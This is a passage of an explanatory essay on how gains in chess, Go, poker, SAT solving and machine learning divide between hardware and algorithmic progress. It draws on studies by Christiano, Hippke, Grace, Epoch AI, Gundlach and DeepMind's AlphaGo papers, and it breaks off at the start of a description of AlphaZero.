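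Christiano proposed two matches. The first runs the old program on its original hardware and finds how little compute the new program needs to beat it. This measures absolute improvement at the task the old program's makers had in mind. The second runs the new program on modern hardware and finds how much compute the old program needs to keep up. This measures absolute improvement plus adaptation to that hardware. Christiano suggested that the results might be very different. The new program might need perhaps 1% of the old hardware's compute to win the first match, while the old program might need 10,000 times the modern hardware's compute to keep up in the second. He offered up to $10,000 for a convincing version of the experiment.

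Software's contribution depends on the level of play at which it is measured. After seeing Hippke's results, Christiano estimated that modern software could have won the 1995 computer championship with about one-fiftieth of the winner's compute. Modern computers would have cut the cost of winning by a factor of well over a thousand, so hardware looked much more important. At the 2015 level, software looked more important to him, because adding compute to the old programs could hardly bring them up to modern strength. Hippke's matches are consistent with this. The older program Rebel needed about 16 million positions per move to play evenly with Stockfish 13 at 20,000, or 800 times as many.

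Elo gaps don't convert cleanly into such ratios. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of methods for measuring research productivity, treats a gap of ΔE points between versions of Stockfish as an efficiency gain of

exp(ΔE / 143)

At a constant conversion rate, a lead of 99 points would be worth a doubling of compute. The 2013 version would then need 14 times as much compute to match the 2021 version if the gap between them is 379 points, and 82 times as much if it is 631. When Hippke measured this directly, the older version needed 32 times as much. A constant rate is convenient for tracking one program over a few years, but it would be misleading over the whole human range, where a doubling can be worth 335 points or 14.

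Some of what counts as software also took a lot of compute to produce. Stockfish's developers test proposed changes on Fishtest, a network of computers that plays games between versions. In 2020 they added a small neural network to judge positions, which caused a visible jump in Stockfish's efficiency. Christiano wanted to leave out opening books, endgame tables and learned rules of thumb if making them had taken more compute than the old program's makers could have paid for. Otherwise, he warned, the experiment could greatly overstate what human programmers had achieved.

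A commenter thought that neural networks undermined the experiment. KataGo, an open-source Go program, reaches 5 dan on one processor core while examining a single position per move. The commenter said that older programs could not reach that rank even on large clusters. But nobody could have trained such a network on ordinary processors, let alone twenty-year-old ones, so the commenter credited new hardware with making neural networks practical. In Christiano's terms, KataGo belongs largely to the third part, software adapted to bigger computers. Christiano replied that evidence about older kinds of software might still help predict how neural networks will improve.

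### Deep Blue and the 486

Deep Blue is the best-known case of using hardware to make a chess program stronger. It had 30 processors running at 120 MHz and 480 chips that IBM designed for chess, and it could examine 200 million positions a second. A good PC at the time had a single 300 MHz processor. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*, IBM heavily upgraded the machine before its May 1997 rematch with Kasparov, which Deep Blue won 3½ to 2½.

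Later software could match Kasparov on much weaker hardware than Deep Blue's. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) calculated that Stockfish 8 would reach his level on a 100 MHz 486, a desktop processor from 1994. That estimate compared old and new computers by their general processing speed. A year later, Hippke compared them by how fast they ran Stockfish, and the estimate moved to a 1997 PC. He thought the later estimate was closer to reality, so the 486 is best treated as the optimistic end of the range.

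IBM reached Kasparov's level in 1997 with special hardware and the software of its day. Ordinary PCs running the software of their day reached it around 2006, so special hardware brought the milestone forward by about nine years. Better software could have done roughly the same, because an ordinary 1997 PC would have been enough with the software of 2016. Hippke called this a hardware overhang.

According to Hippke's table, Stockfish 8 needs to examine only about 80,000 positions per move to reach a rating of 2,850, while Deep Blue could examine 2,500 times as many in a second. The comparison is rough, because the ratings come from different pools and Deep Blue's special chips did a different amount of work per position than Stockfish does. Even so, a gap that large suggests that Stockfish is far better than Deep Blue at choosing which continuations to ignore.

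Hippke found that the overhang shrank on the slowest machines, where no program can do very much. Leela Chess Zero, an engine built around a neural network, needed about twice as much compute as Stockfish 8 to reach 3,000 on a 200 MHz Pentium, and some networks would not fit in an old machine's memory. A new method may therefore make little use of old hardware, even if plenty is available.

### Other problems with fixed rules

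Another commenter on Christiano's post objected that chess is a poor guide to AI in general. Researchers who want to measure progress choose chess because it has a long record of steady improvement, but a long record also means that progress was slow. Comparing chess with other classical computing problems can partly test whether it is unusual.

Satisfiability, or SAT, is the problem of finding values of true and false that make a logical formula true. In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT Solving* (2020), Fichte, Hecher and Szeider compared old solvers on a new computer with new solvers on an old one, which requires no rule for sharing credit between hardware and software. They ran solvers from 1996 to 2003 on a 2019 computer, and solvers from 2016 to 2019 on a 1999 computer with a 467 MHz processor. Each solver had 900 seconds per problem. They concluded that algorithms had contributed at least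 as much as hardware over the two decades. They had to choose problems that were neither hopeless for the old systems nor trivial for the new ones, and they cautioned that no such comparison can be complete.

Grace used the results of SAT competitions, following 189 industrial and handcrafted problems that appeared in consecutive contests between 2007 and 2011. The best solving time fell by an average of 35% over two years. Times improved by 9% a year on problems that had taken less than a second, and by 24% a year on those that had taken more than 100 seconds. As in chess, newer software had an advantage mainly on harder tasks.

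Examples chosen in hindsight suggest much faster progress. One SAT problem took 1,805 seconds to solve in 1994 and a hundredth of a second in 2001, but it comes from a collection that a researcher selected to illustrate fast progress. It is also unclear which computers produced the times.

Software for integer programming, which looks for the best plan when some quantities must be whole numbers, improved faster than software for SAT. On fixed, modern hardware, some integer programming solvers roughly doubled in speed every year. For one kind of linear programming, a related problem without the whole-number restriction, Grace reports a 3,300-fold speedup from algorithms and a 1,600-fold speedup from hardware over the same period. If those gains simply multiply, the order of the upgrades doesn't matter, and algorithms supplied 52% of the total on a logarithmic scale. Grace warns that people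 drew attention to these problems because progress on them had been so large.

The available data do not show how much of the progress in factoring large numbers came from hardware and how much from software. The record grew from about 20 digits in the 1970s to 222 digits, or about 5.5 digits a year. But the processor time used for each record also rose about ten-thousandfold after 1990, so the growth reflects both better methods and much more computation. Across all the domains she studied, Grace estimated that algorithms contributed 50% to 100% as much as hardware, which means hardware accounted for between half and two thirds of the total gains. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* repeats that range with low confidence.

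The survey by Thompson and Sherry covers many more problems. For problems of moderate size, it found that 30% to 43% of algorithm families had improved at least as much as hardware. *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, which appears to be another version of the survey, counts an algorithm as an improvement if it reduces how fast the worst-case work grows with the size of the problem. The value of such an improvement therefore depends heavily on problem size, and MIT News quotes Thompson as saying that algorithms become substantially more important than hardware at billions of data points.

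Computing Community Consortium (2024) gives the example of finding the run of consecutive numbers in a list that has the largest sum. For a list of n numbers, the number of steps grows as n³ with early algorithms but only as n with later ones, so the speedup grows as n². For a million numbers, the later algorithms reduce the number of steps by a factor of a trillion, while hardware improved about 30,000-fold over thirty years. For 100 numbers, the reduction is only a factor of 10,000. The change of algorithm therefore contributed more than hardware only for lists longer than about 173 numbers.

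## How are gains in machine learning divided between compute and algorithms?

Machine-learning researchers put hardware and software on one scale by asking how much compute a better method saves. Suppose an old method needs 1,000 units of training compute to reach a certain accuracy and a new one needs 250. The new method has a compute-equivalent gain of 4, because the old one would need four times as much compute to match it. A lab's effective compute is then

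effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

If the lab also uses eight times as much physical compute, its effective compute grows 32-fold, which is five doublings. Physical compute supplied three and the new method two, so compute's share is 60%. The order of the two upgrades mattered for chess programs, but it makes no difference here, only because the new method is assumed to save the same fraction of compute in small training runs as in large ones. The estimates made before 2025 mostly rest on that assumption.

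### Three early estimates

Hernandez and Brown (2020) measured how much compute it took to train a network to the accuracy of AlexNet, which won the ImageNet contest in 2012. By 2019 it took 44 times less, so efficiency had doubled about every 16 months. The method is simple, but it tracks a single level of accuracy, which the best classifiers had far surpassed by 2019.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) fitted a statistical model to the past results of ImageNet classifiers and used Shapley values to divide the progress among compute, data and algorithms. They estimated that better algorithms contributed about as much as more compute. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* gives their rate of algorithmic progress as 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, with an 80% interval from 0.244 to 0.775. This means the compute needed for a given accuracy fell about 2.5-fold a year, plausibly between 1.8-fold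 and 6-fold.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) found that the compute language models needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Physical compute grew about ten-million-fold, so it accounted for roughly 60% of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale.

### Looking for the 22,000

Like Grace's estimate for chess software, that figure is the gain left over after accounting for compute, so it doesn't show which algorithms were responsible. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the individual inventions and add up their gains in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*.

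The best-known invention of the period is the Transformer, a type of neural network introduced in 2017 and used in nearly all current language models. When it predicts the next word, it can draw directly on any earlier word in the passage. The LSTM (long short-term memory network), which it replaced, reads text in order and has to keep whatever it will need later in a running memory.

Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and replaced one component at a time with an older version. They measured how much more compute the network needed to reach the same loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. The largest gain, a factor of 1.87, came from moving a step that keeps the network's internal numbers in a stable range. A better optimiser, the rule that adjusts the parameters, gave a factor of 1.67, and a better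 way of encoding word order gave 1.44. Different schedules for the size of the training steps changed the result by less than 5%.

The gains from individual changes do not multiply when the changes are combined. When the researchers reversed four of the changes made since 2017 together, they measured a gain of 1.33 times, while multiplying the separate gains gives 3.55. For the whole step from an LSTM to a modern Transformer, they measured 7.9 times, while multiplying gives 21.7. They attribute the shortfall to components being suited to one another. A Model T engine would probably run worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, so swapping it in would exaggerate how much engines have improved. The size of the shortfall is less certain than its direction, because estimating the measured gains from individual training runs instead of fitted curves changes 1.33 to 2.7 and 7.9 to 5.9.

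Gundlach and colleagues then used rough figures from other studies for the improvements they could not test. They allowed a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word, 3 for better datasets and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into pieces. The total came to about 76, leaving a factor of 290 unexplained.

### Gains that grow with compute

The missing factor might come from inventions that save more in large training runs than in small ones. To test this, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes, from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and fitted each family with a scaling law of the form

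L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute, A is a constant, and 1.9 is their estimate of the unpredictability in text that no model can remove. A larger α means loss falls faster as compute grows. They found an α of 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. A Transformer without the four later changes had an α of 0.089, almost the same as the modern one's. So the later changes save a roughly constant fraction of compute, while the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute.

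Within the range they tested, the advantage rose from 7.9 times at a weaker level of performance to 29 times at a stronger one. The two fitted curves imply that it grows as

C^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ≈ C^0.39

where C is the Transformer's compute. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 2.4. At the budgets of 2017, the estimated gain is about 77 times.

The other change whose benefit grows with scale is a rule for dividing compute between model size and training data. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers to put most of any extra compute into larger models. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed with a model called Chinchilla that model size and training data should grow about equally. With ten times the compute, a developer following Kaplan would build a model about 5.4 times as large and train it on 1.9 times as much text, while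 one following Chinchilla would increase both about 3.2-fold. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the newer rule reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at the scale of 2023 training runs and would reduce it further at larger scales. Their estimate assumes that developers had been following Kaplan's rule, but for many models there is no record of how developers divided their compute.

The general trend among notable models gives a 2023 training budget of 1.3 × 10²² operations. At that budget, the reconstructed gain is about 3,360-fold. Switching from the LSTM to a Transformer trained by Kaplan's rule contributes a factor of 352, the Chinchilla rule 3.7, and everything else about 2.6. On a logarithmic scale, the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule account for 88% of the reconstructed gain. The total is smaller than 22,000 by a factor of 6.5.

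### Why the split is not unique

When an algorithm's gain depends on scale, there is no single correct way to divide progress between compute and algorithms. Suppose a lab replaces its LSTM with a Transformer and raises its compute budget a hundredfold. Suppose also that at the old budget the Transformer performs as well as an LSTM with 8 times the compute, and that this multiple grows 2.4-fold with each tenfold increase in budget. At the new budget the multiple is 8 × 2.4², or about 46, so the final model performs as well as an LSTM with about 4,600 times the original compute.

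If the lab changes the method first, the method gets credit for a factor of 8 and the budget for the remaining factor of 575. If it raises the budget first, the budget gets credit for a factor of 100 and the method for 46. On a logarithmic scale, the method's share of the total gain is 25% in the first case and 45% in the second. The same problem arises in chess, where much of the gain appeared only when new software ran on new machines.

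The yearly rate of progress also depends on which older models the new ones are compared with. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, but they stay a constant 2 times as efficient as ordinary Transformers, so the growth rate by that comparison is zero. If LSTMs are the baseline, a lab could record rapid algorithmic progress for years without inventing anything, by training the same Transformer with more compute.

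The figures are much less certain than the argument. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) notes that the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ operations, so the 2023 budget is more than 100,000 times larger. If the true gap between the two slopes were 25% smaller or larger, the total gain could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860, even with the measured result at 10¹⁶ operations held fixed. Epoch AI reported a total gain of more than 20,000 at 10²³ operations, but the paper's later revision gives 3,360 at a budget about eight times smaller. The gain grows by a factor of 2.4 with each tenfold increase in compute, so the smaller budget explains only about a factor of two of the difference.

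Nobody has spent years learning how to train large LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap between them and Transformers. The Transformer and the Chinchilla rule still supplied most of the gain when Gundlach and colleagues varied the slopes, so their importance seems fairly safe, but the 88% is a rough figure.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) accept that the algorithms of this period favoured large scale but question what that means. They give an extreme example in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising A further has no effect unless T also grows.

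But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that algorithms may have developed this way because compute was growing. Researchers who expected larger compute budgets every year had good reason to look for methods that would work well at those budgets. Under a fixed budget, they would have had no reason to develop such methods and no way to test them, and they might have found better ways to use small training runs instead. Cunningham and colleagues offer little evidence for this beyond the remark that university labs already look for such improvements to some extent. If they are right, the measurements reflect which algorithms researchers chose to look for, and a field with little compute might have progressed quickly in a different way.

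### How fast is progress now?

Recent estimates of the yearly rate range from under 2-fold to 60-fold. They measure different things, and some are very sensitive to small errors.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability score. They assumed that a model's score equals k × ln(F) + b, where F is its training compute, k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of its algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given score falls by a factor of

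exp(Δb / k)

Estimating k requires models of different sizes built by the same recipe, and only three generations of Meta's Llama models had enough data. The average k was 0.168. With Δb at 0.297 a year, this means the compute needed fell about 6-fold a year. Because k is in the denominator of an exponent, small differences in k change this estimate greatly. Using k from one Llama generation alone gave a 4-fold reduction a year, while using another gave 20-fold, and the full range was 1- to 50-fold.

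A much higher estimate, 16-fold to 60-fold a year, comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. The analysis fits a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached a given capability with the least compute. It measures catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model's capability falls. The estimate also includes gains from post-training, the training after pretraining that can, for example, teach models to reason at length.

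Matching an existing model's capabilities can take far less compute than reaching them first. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with about 3% of its training compute. Researchers usually count only the small model's compute, so they record a large efficiency gain that would not have been possible without the large model. Developers may also train newer models towards the benchmarks, which makes the models look more efficient than they are in ordinary use.

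The older language estimate assumes that all labs had equally good algorithms at any given date. Whitfill (2025) pointed out that labs choose how much compute to use partly according to how good their methods are. If the labs with the best methods also buy the most compute, the fit will overstate the contribution of compute. If labs with poor methods use extra compute to make up for them, the fit will understate it. According to Epoch AI, correcting for this might reduce the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine. Anson Ho, who wrote the essay and led the 2024 study, called the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal", but he still puts current progress at around 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold.

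The lowest recent figure comes from a competition, running since 2024, to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight graphics cards, using the same data and about the same model size. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) estimates from the records that efficiency at this scale rose about 1.6-fold a year from 2019 to 2026. Nearly all of the speed-up came from doing fewer operations rather than running the same operations faster. The rules exclude better data, and some of the winning tricks may not work on larger models.

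The same essay breaks down the fall in the cost of training GPT-2, from roughly $50,000 when OpenAI trained it in 2019 to $672 when the researcher Andrej Karpathy reproduced it in 2024. Cheaper hardware accounts for about a factor of 10, fewer operations for about 3, and fuller use of the chips for the remaining factor of a little over 2. The original training run is poorly documented, so the gain from fuller use of the chips could be close to zero.

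| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | image classifiers, 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold | none |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | image classifiers | 2.5-fold | 1.8 to 6 |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) | language pretraining, 2012–2023 | about 3-fold | 1.5 to 64, on updated data |
| Gundlach and colleagues | language pretraining, with budgets on the trend among notable models, 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold | very wide |
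| Gundlach | one small language model on fixed data, 2019–2026 | 1.6-fold | none |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | scores on many benchmarks | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| MIRI | catching up, with post-training, 2023–2025 | 16-fold to 60-fold | as stated |
| Epoch AI | best guess for all training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

Some of what these studies call algorithmic progress is better data. Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that better data accounts for most of it. He points to the data-labelling companies Scale AI and Surge AI, which each have revenue of around $1 billion. As far as he can tell, most of that comes from the big AI labs. He also suspects that Llama 2 would still answer questions about obscure forum posts from 2008 better than the newer Qwen3. Developers have chosen training data suited to the abilities people want to measure, so less compute is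 wasted on the rest.

Gundlach is only partly persuaded by Millidge's claim. Karpathy matched GPT-2 on one benchmark with less than a third of the original training text, but OpenAI had probably trained on a small dataset many times. Much of the saving may therefore come from using data better. Gundlach finds the claim more plausible for specialised benchmarks, such as those in advanced mathematics.

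The physical compute used to train models has grown 4-fold to 5-fold a year since 2010, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite. At a growth rate of 4.5-fold a year, physical compute accounts for about 67% of the growth in effective compute if algorithms improve 2.1-fold a year, 58% if they improve 3-fold and 40% if they improve 10-fold. Most of the estimates are compatible with a roughly even split, but they are too uncertain to show whether compute or algorithms contribute more.

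### What the rates imply for crossing times

These studies measure d, the time compute takes to double, in the crossing-time formula (R / b) × d. Physical training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, doubling about every five and a half months. With algorithms also improving 3-fold a year, effective compute doubles about every three months. The compute used by chess programs grew 38% a year, doubling every 26 months. Because chess software improved too, the fair comparison is probably between physical compute in the two fields, which doubled more than four times as often in machine learning. This is a good reason to expect faster crossings in domains that neural networks entered after 2012.

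It does much less to explain why one of those domains was faster than another. The central estimates for images and language are nearly the same, at 2.5-fold and about 3-fold a year, and the range for images lies inside the much wider range for language. The studies also do not measure R / b, the number of doublings between a beginner and the best human. A lower loss on text does not correspond to a fixed level of human skill, and AlexNet's accuracy is only a single point on a human scale. The estimates do not cover domains such as robotic grasping, where a slow rate might be most informative.

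If gains from algorithms grow with scale, though, fields can progress at different speeds even with access to the same published methods. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithmic advances from 2012 to 2023 made training only about 20 times more efficient at 10¹⁶ operations, less than the improvement in hardware over a similar period, but about 3,360 times more efficient at 1.3 × 10²² operations. A field limited to small training runs would have missed most of the benefit of the Transformer.

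## Can one new algorithm turn a slow crossing into a fast one?

Go is a good test because its programs changed method twice, in 2006 and again between 2014 and 2016, and ratings from before and after each change still exist.

### Why chess search failed at Go

Chess programs look ahead and score the resulting positions with a quick formula that mostly counts pieces. Both steps are harder in Go. *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* (Gelly and colleagues, 2012) reports that a player has about 200 possible moves per turn, compared with 37 in chess. Without pruning, looking four moves ahead would produce 1.6 billion positions in Go and about 1.9 million in chess. Counting territory is little help in scoring them, because the player with less territory often has the better strategic position, and a stone played at the start can affect the result hundreds of moves later. The best formulas judged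 positions at a beginner's level.

Go on a 9×9 board has fewer legal positions than chess and a similar number of moves per turn. Yet *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Coulom, 2006) noted that even on this small board, chess methods failed to produce a player stronger than experienced humans. So the number of moves can't have been the whole reason these methods failed at Go. Chess programs stop looking ahead at quiet positions, where counting pieces is fairly reliable, but most Go positions are unsettled even when neither side can capture anything.

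### Judging a position by playing it out

Monte Carlo evaluation replaces the formula with the average result of many playouts, which are games the program finishes from the position by picking random moves for both sides. This works because a finished game is easy to score. Brügmann wrote a Go program of this kind in 1993, but it was "not taken seriously", according to Coulom's slides *The Monte Carlo Revolution in Go*.

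A plain average can be badly wrong. If a move wins against nearly every reply but loses to one, random playouts will rate it highly, while a good opponent will find the one reply. Coulom's algorithm of 2006, Monte Carlo tree search, deals with this by building a tree of positions and giving more playouts to the moves that have done well for whichever side is to play. It repeats four steps until time runs out:

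1. Starting from the current position, the program moves down the tree, picking the highest-scoring move at each position.
2. When it reaches the edge of the tree, it finishes the game with random or nearly random moves.
3. It adds the result to the record of every position it passed through in the tree.
4. It adds the first new position from the playout to the tree.

Kocsis and Szepesvári published the best-known rule for scoring moves in the same year. In the notation of Coulom's *Monte-Carlo Tree Search in Crazy Stone*, a move's score is

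W/N + c × √(ln t / N)

where N is the number of playouts that tried the move, W is how many of them it won, t is the number of playouts from that position and c sets how much the program explores. Suppose move A has won 60 of 100 playouts and move B has won 5 of 10. With c at 0.5, A scores 0.60 + 0.11 = 0.71 and B scores 0.50 + 0.34 = 0.84, so the program tries B next. If B goes on winning half its playouts, its score will fall below A's after about 28 tries, and the program will return to A. Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that, with a large enough c, the choice converges on the best move as the playouts continue, although this can take a very long time.

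The first results were modest. Coulom's program, Crazy Stone, won a six-round 9×9 tournament, but he put the win down largely to luck. Against GNU Go, an older kind of program, it won 25% of games with four minutes of thinking time and 36% with sixteen. Coulom doubted that searching a whole 19×19 board was reasonable. A year later MoGo, another Monte Carlo program, beat the older programs at 19×19.

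### Faster progress, then slower

Before Monte Carlo tree search, the strongest Go programs ranked 6 kyu on KGS, an online Go server. Gelly and colleagues report that Zen, a Monte Carlo program, had since reached 4 dan, which put it in the top 5% of about 30,000 ranked players. That is a gain of nine ranks in about six years, or 1.5 a year, whereas Grace found a long-run average of about one a year.

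Faster computers supplied part of that gain. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, treat 230 Elo points as roughly one amateur dan rank. Go programs' compute doubled about once a year, by Thompson and colleagues' figures, and each doubling added around 100 points. Six doublings would add between two and three ranks, which leaves about six ranks for better methods. If anything, this split overstates hardware's contribution, because the 100-point figure comes from Monte Carlo programs, and older tree searches were harder to spread across many processors.

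The six ranks also include refinements made after 2006. One of them, rapid action value estimation, relies on the fact that a good point on a Go board often stays good whatever happens elsewhere. The program scores a move using every playout in which it appears later on, so it needs far fewer playouts to estimate the move's value. Gelly and Silver (2011) report in *Monte-Carlo tree search and rapid action value estimation in computer Go* that, with this and one other extension, MoGo became the first program to reach dan level on the 9×9 board.

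Go programs had improved in spurts before. In a yearly challenge against strong young players, the handicap at which programs could win fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year, but during another period it did not fall for three years. The gain after 2006 was larger, however, and appeared in several programs at once.

Progress then slowed. By 2015 the best commercial programs, Crazy Stone and Zen, had reached 6 dan, only two ranks above Zen's level in the 2012 article. Monte Carlo tree search had sped up the crossing, but professionals were still well ahead. When Zen beat one in 2010, it had a six-stone handicap in its favor.

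### Networks that suggest moves and judge positions

Random playouts often misjudge a position, and around 2014 several groups tried neural networks instead. They treated the board as a 19×19 picture and used convolutional networks, which scan pictures for patterns and had recently transformed image classification. The best network from outside Google DeepMind predicted an expert's next move 44.4% of the time. Networks of this kind won only 11% of their games against Pachi when choosing moves without look-ahead.

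DeepMind's AlphaGo used neural networks to suggest moves and judge positions. DeepMind first trained a policy network, which gives a probability for each possible move, on about 30 million positions from games between strong amateurs. It predicted 57.0% of their moves. DeepMind then improved a copy of the network through self-play, adjusting it to favour moves that led to wins. Without any search, this copy won 85% of its games against the Go program Pachi, which ran 100,000 simulations per move.

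The value network, which estimates who will win from a given position, was harder to train. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone but share a result, so a network trained on complete human games memorised the results. Its error was 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on new ones. The designers therefore generated 30 million self-play games and took a single position from each. Training on these positions brought the two errors to 0.226 and 0.234. A single evaluation by the value network was then nearly as accurate as averaging playouts by the strong policy network, and used one 15,000th of the computation.

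AlphaGo put both networks inside Monte Carlo tree search. On the way down the tree, each move gets a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the policy network's probability for the move and N is the number of visits so far. At the edge of the tree, AlphaGo scores the position as

V = (1 − λ)v + λz

where v is the value network's estimate, z is the result of one fast playout and λ is 0.5. Oddly, the policy network that imitated humans worked better in the search than the stronger one that had trained by self-play. Silver and colleagues suggest that people consider a wider range of promising moves.

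In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, five games to none. It examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov, but did far more computation on each. Thompson and colleagues estimate very roughly that the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 used about 7,500 times Deep Blue's computing power.

### AlphaGo with parts removed

Silver and colleagues also tested versions of AlphaGo with parts missing by having them play one another and other programs. Each version had five seconds per move on one machine with 48 CPUs and 8 GPUs. Versions without the policy network used a simpler pattern-matching rule to suggest moves.

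| Policy network | Value network | Playouts | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 2,890 |
| yes | no | yes | 2,416 |
| yes | yes | no | 2,177 |
| no | yes | yes | 2,077 |
| no | yes | no | 1,655 |
| yes, without search | no | no | 1,517 |
| no | no | yes | 1,457 |

On the same scale Crazy Stone rated 1,929 and Fan Hui 2,908.

The two networks together added 1,433 points to the version with playouts alone. The policy network accounts for 813 of those points if it is added second and 959 if it is added first, or 57% to 67% of the gain. The order matters much less than it did for hardware and software in chess. However, the version with playouts alone was weaker than Crazy Stone, the best existing program, because its playouts contained less knowledge of Go. AlphaGo's lead over Crazy Stone was 961 points.

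AlphaGo depended on the search method of 2006 as well as on the new networks. In the table, the policy network without search rated 1,517, well below Crazy Stone. The playouts mattered less in the long run, and the later AlphaGo Zero did not use them.

Extra hardware helped AlphaGo a great deal at first and then much less. In tests at two seconds per move, going from one graphics processor to two added 557 points to its rating, but going from four to eight added only 40. A version spread over many machines, with 280 graphics processors, was rated 3,168, which is 278 points more than the single machine with eight, or about 54 points per doubling of processors.

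### Poker

In poker, the decisive algorithm came well before the hardest victories. Players hide their cards, and a program that always bet the same way with the same hand would reveal its hand, so it has to mix its moves in the right proportions. In 2007 Zinkevich and colleagues at the University of Alberta introduced counterfactual regret minimisation, which finds such a mixture through self-play by minimising regret, a measure of how much better a move would have done than the program's current mixture.

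Suppose a program folds, calls and raises a third of the time each at one decision. Against its opponent's current strategy, folding is worth −4 chips, calling 2 and raising 5, so the mixture earns 1 on average. Subtracting that average from each move's value gives regrets of −5, 1 and 4. For the next round, the program drops moves with negative regret and plays the rest in proportion to their regrets, so it calls 20% of the time and raises 80%.

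The opponent is also learning. If it adapts so that raising is now worth −3, the new mixture earns −2 and the new regrets are −2, 4 and −1. Adding these to the old regrets gives −7, 5 and 3, so the program now calls 62.5% of the time and raises 37.5%. The full method does this at every decision in the game. It weights each regret by the probability that the cards and the opponent's choices would lead to that decision if the program always played to reach it, which is why the regret is called "counterfactual". The example assumes the same weight in both rounds. In a two-player game, the average of all these mixtures approaches a strategy that no opponent can beat in the long run.

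In 2008, a year after the method appeared, the Alberta program Polaris narrowly beat a group of professionals at two-player limit hold'em, in which bet sizes are fixed. Victory at no-limit hold'em, where players choose how much to bet, came ten years after the method appeared. In 2017, Carnegie Mellon University's Libratus beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands. The limit game has on the order of 10¹⁴ decision points and the no-limit version about 10¹⁶¹. The no-limit game was too large for the 2007 method to be run on it directly, so Libratus's developers had to group similar situations together and have the program recalculate its strategy during play.

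### Old ideas and new hardware

Most of AlphaGo's techniques were decades old. Researchers had trained convolutional networks to play Go in the 1990s, reaching weak kyu level on small boards, and the rule that adjusted AlphaGo's policy network during self-play dates from 1992. The main change may have been in computing power. Training AlphaGo's networks took 50 graphics processors about three weeks on human moves, a day on self-play and a week on judging positions, which would have taken a single processor about four years.

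In 2020, the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker made a general version of this argument, which she called "the hardware lottery". She argued that an idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Neural networks spend most of their time multiplying large grids of numbers. Ordinary processors did this slowly, while graphics processors, developed for video games, could do many of the multiplications at once. On this view, the timing of AlphaGo's success depended a lot on the video game market, and some other approach to Go may have lost because nobody built chips that suited it. The second claim is hard to test without such chips.

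AlphaGo's tests show how much a network's usefulness depends on its speed. Silver and colleagues tested a more accurate policy network that took 55 milliseconds per position, compared with 4.8 for the match version. It won 69% of games against the match version when both played without search, but 5% when both used search with equal thinking time.

Still, hardware alone had not been enough. Crazy Stone trailed AlphaGo by 961 points in 2015. At 100 points per doubling of computing power and one doubling a year, faster computers would have taken nearly ten years to close that gap, and longer if the gains kept shrinking. Experts had expected a similar delay, according to Silver and colleagues, with a computer victory over a professional thought to be at least a decade away. Even with a single graphics processor, AlphaGo was rated 2,181, about 250 points above Crazy Stone, though it also used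 somewhat more CPUs than Crazy Stone did.

Hardware explains less of the progress in poker. Pluribus, a successor to Libratus, beat professionals at six-player no-limit hold'em in 2019 without graphics processors, and its makers estimated that training it cost about $150 in rented computing. Libratus had needed a supercomputer two years earlier for a game with only two players, so most of the saving must have come from better methods.

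Rapid progress in Go required both the hardware and the algorithm. Graphics processors had been on sale for years before AlphaGo, but Crazy Stone and Zen ran without them because random playouts made little use of them. Neural networks gave Go programs a way to use this overhang of idle capacity. In 1995, the same networks would have had no comparable hardware to run on.

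## What do self-play and perfect simulators contribute?

AlphaGo learned from both human games and self-play, but DeepMind later dropped the human games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which started from random play and learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) from the rules alone.

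### The AlphaZero loop

AlphaZero repeats five steps:

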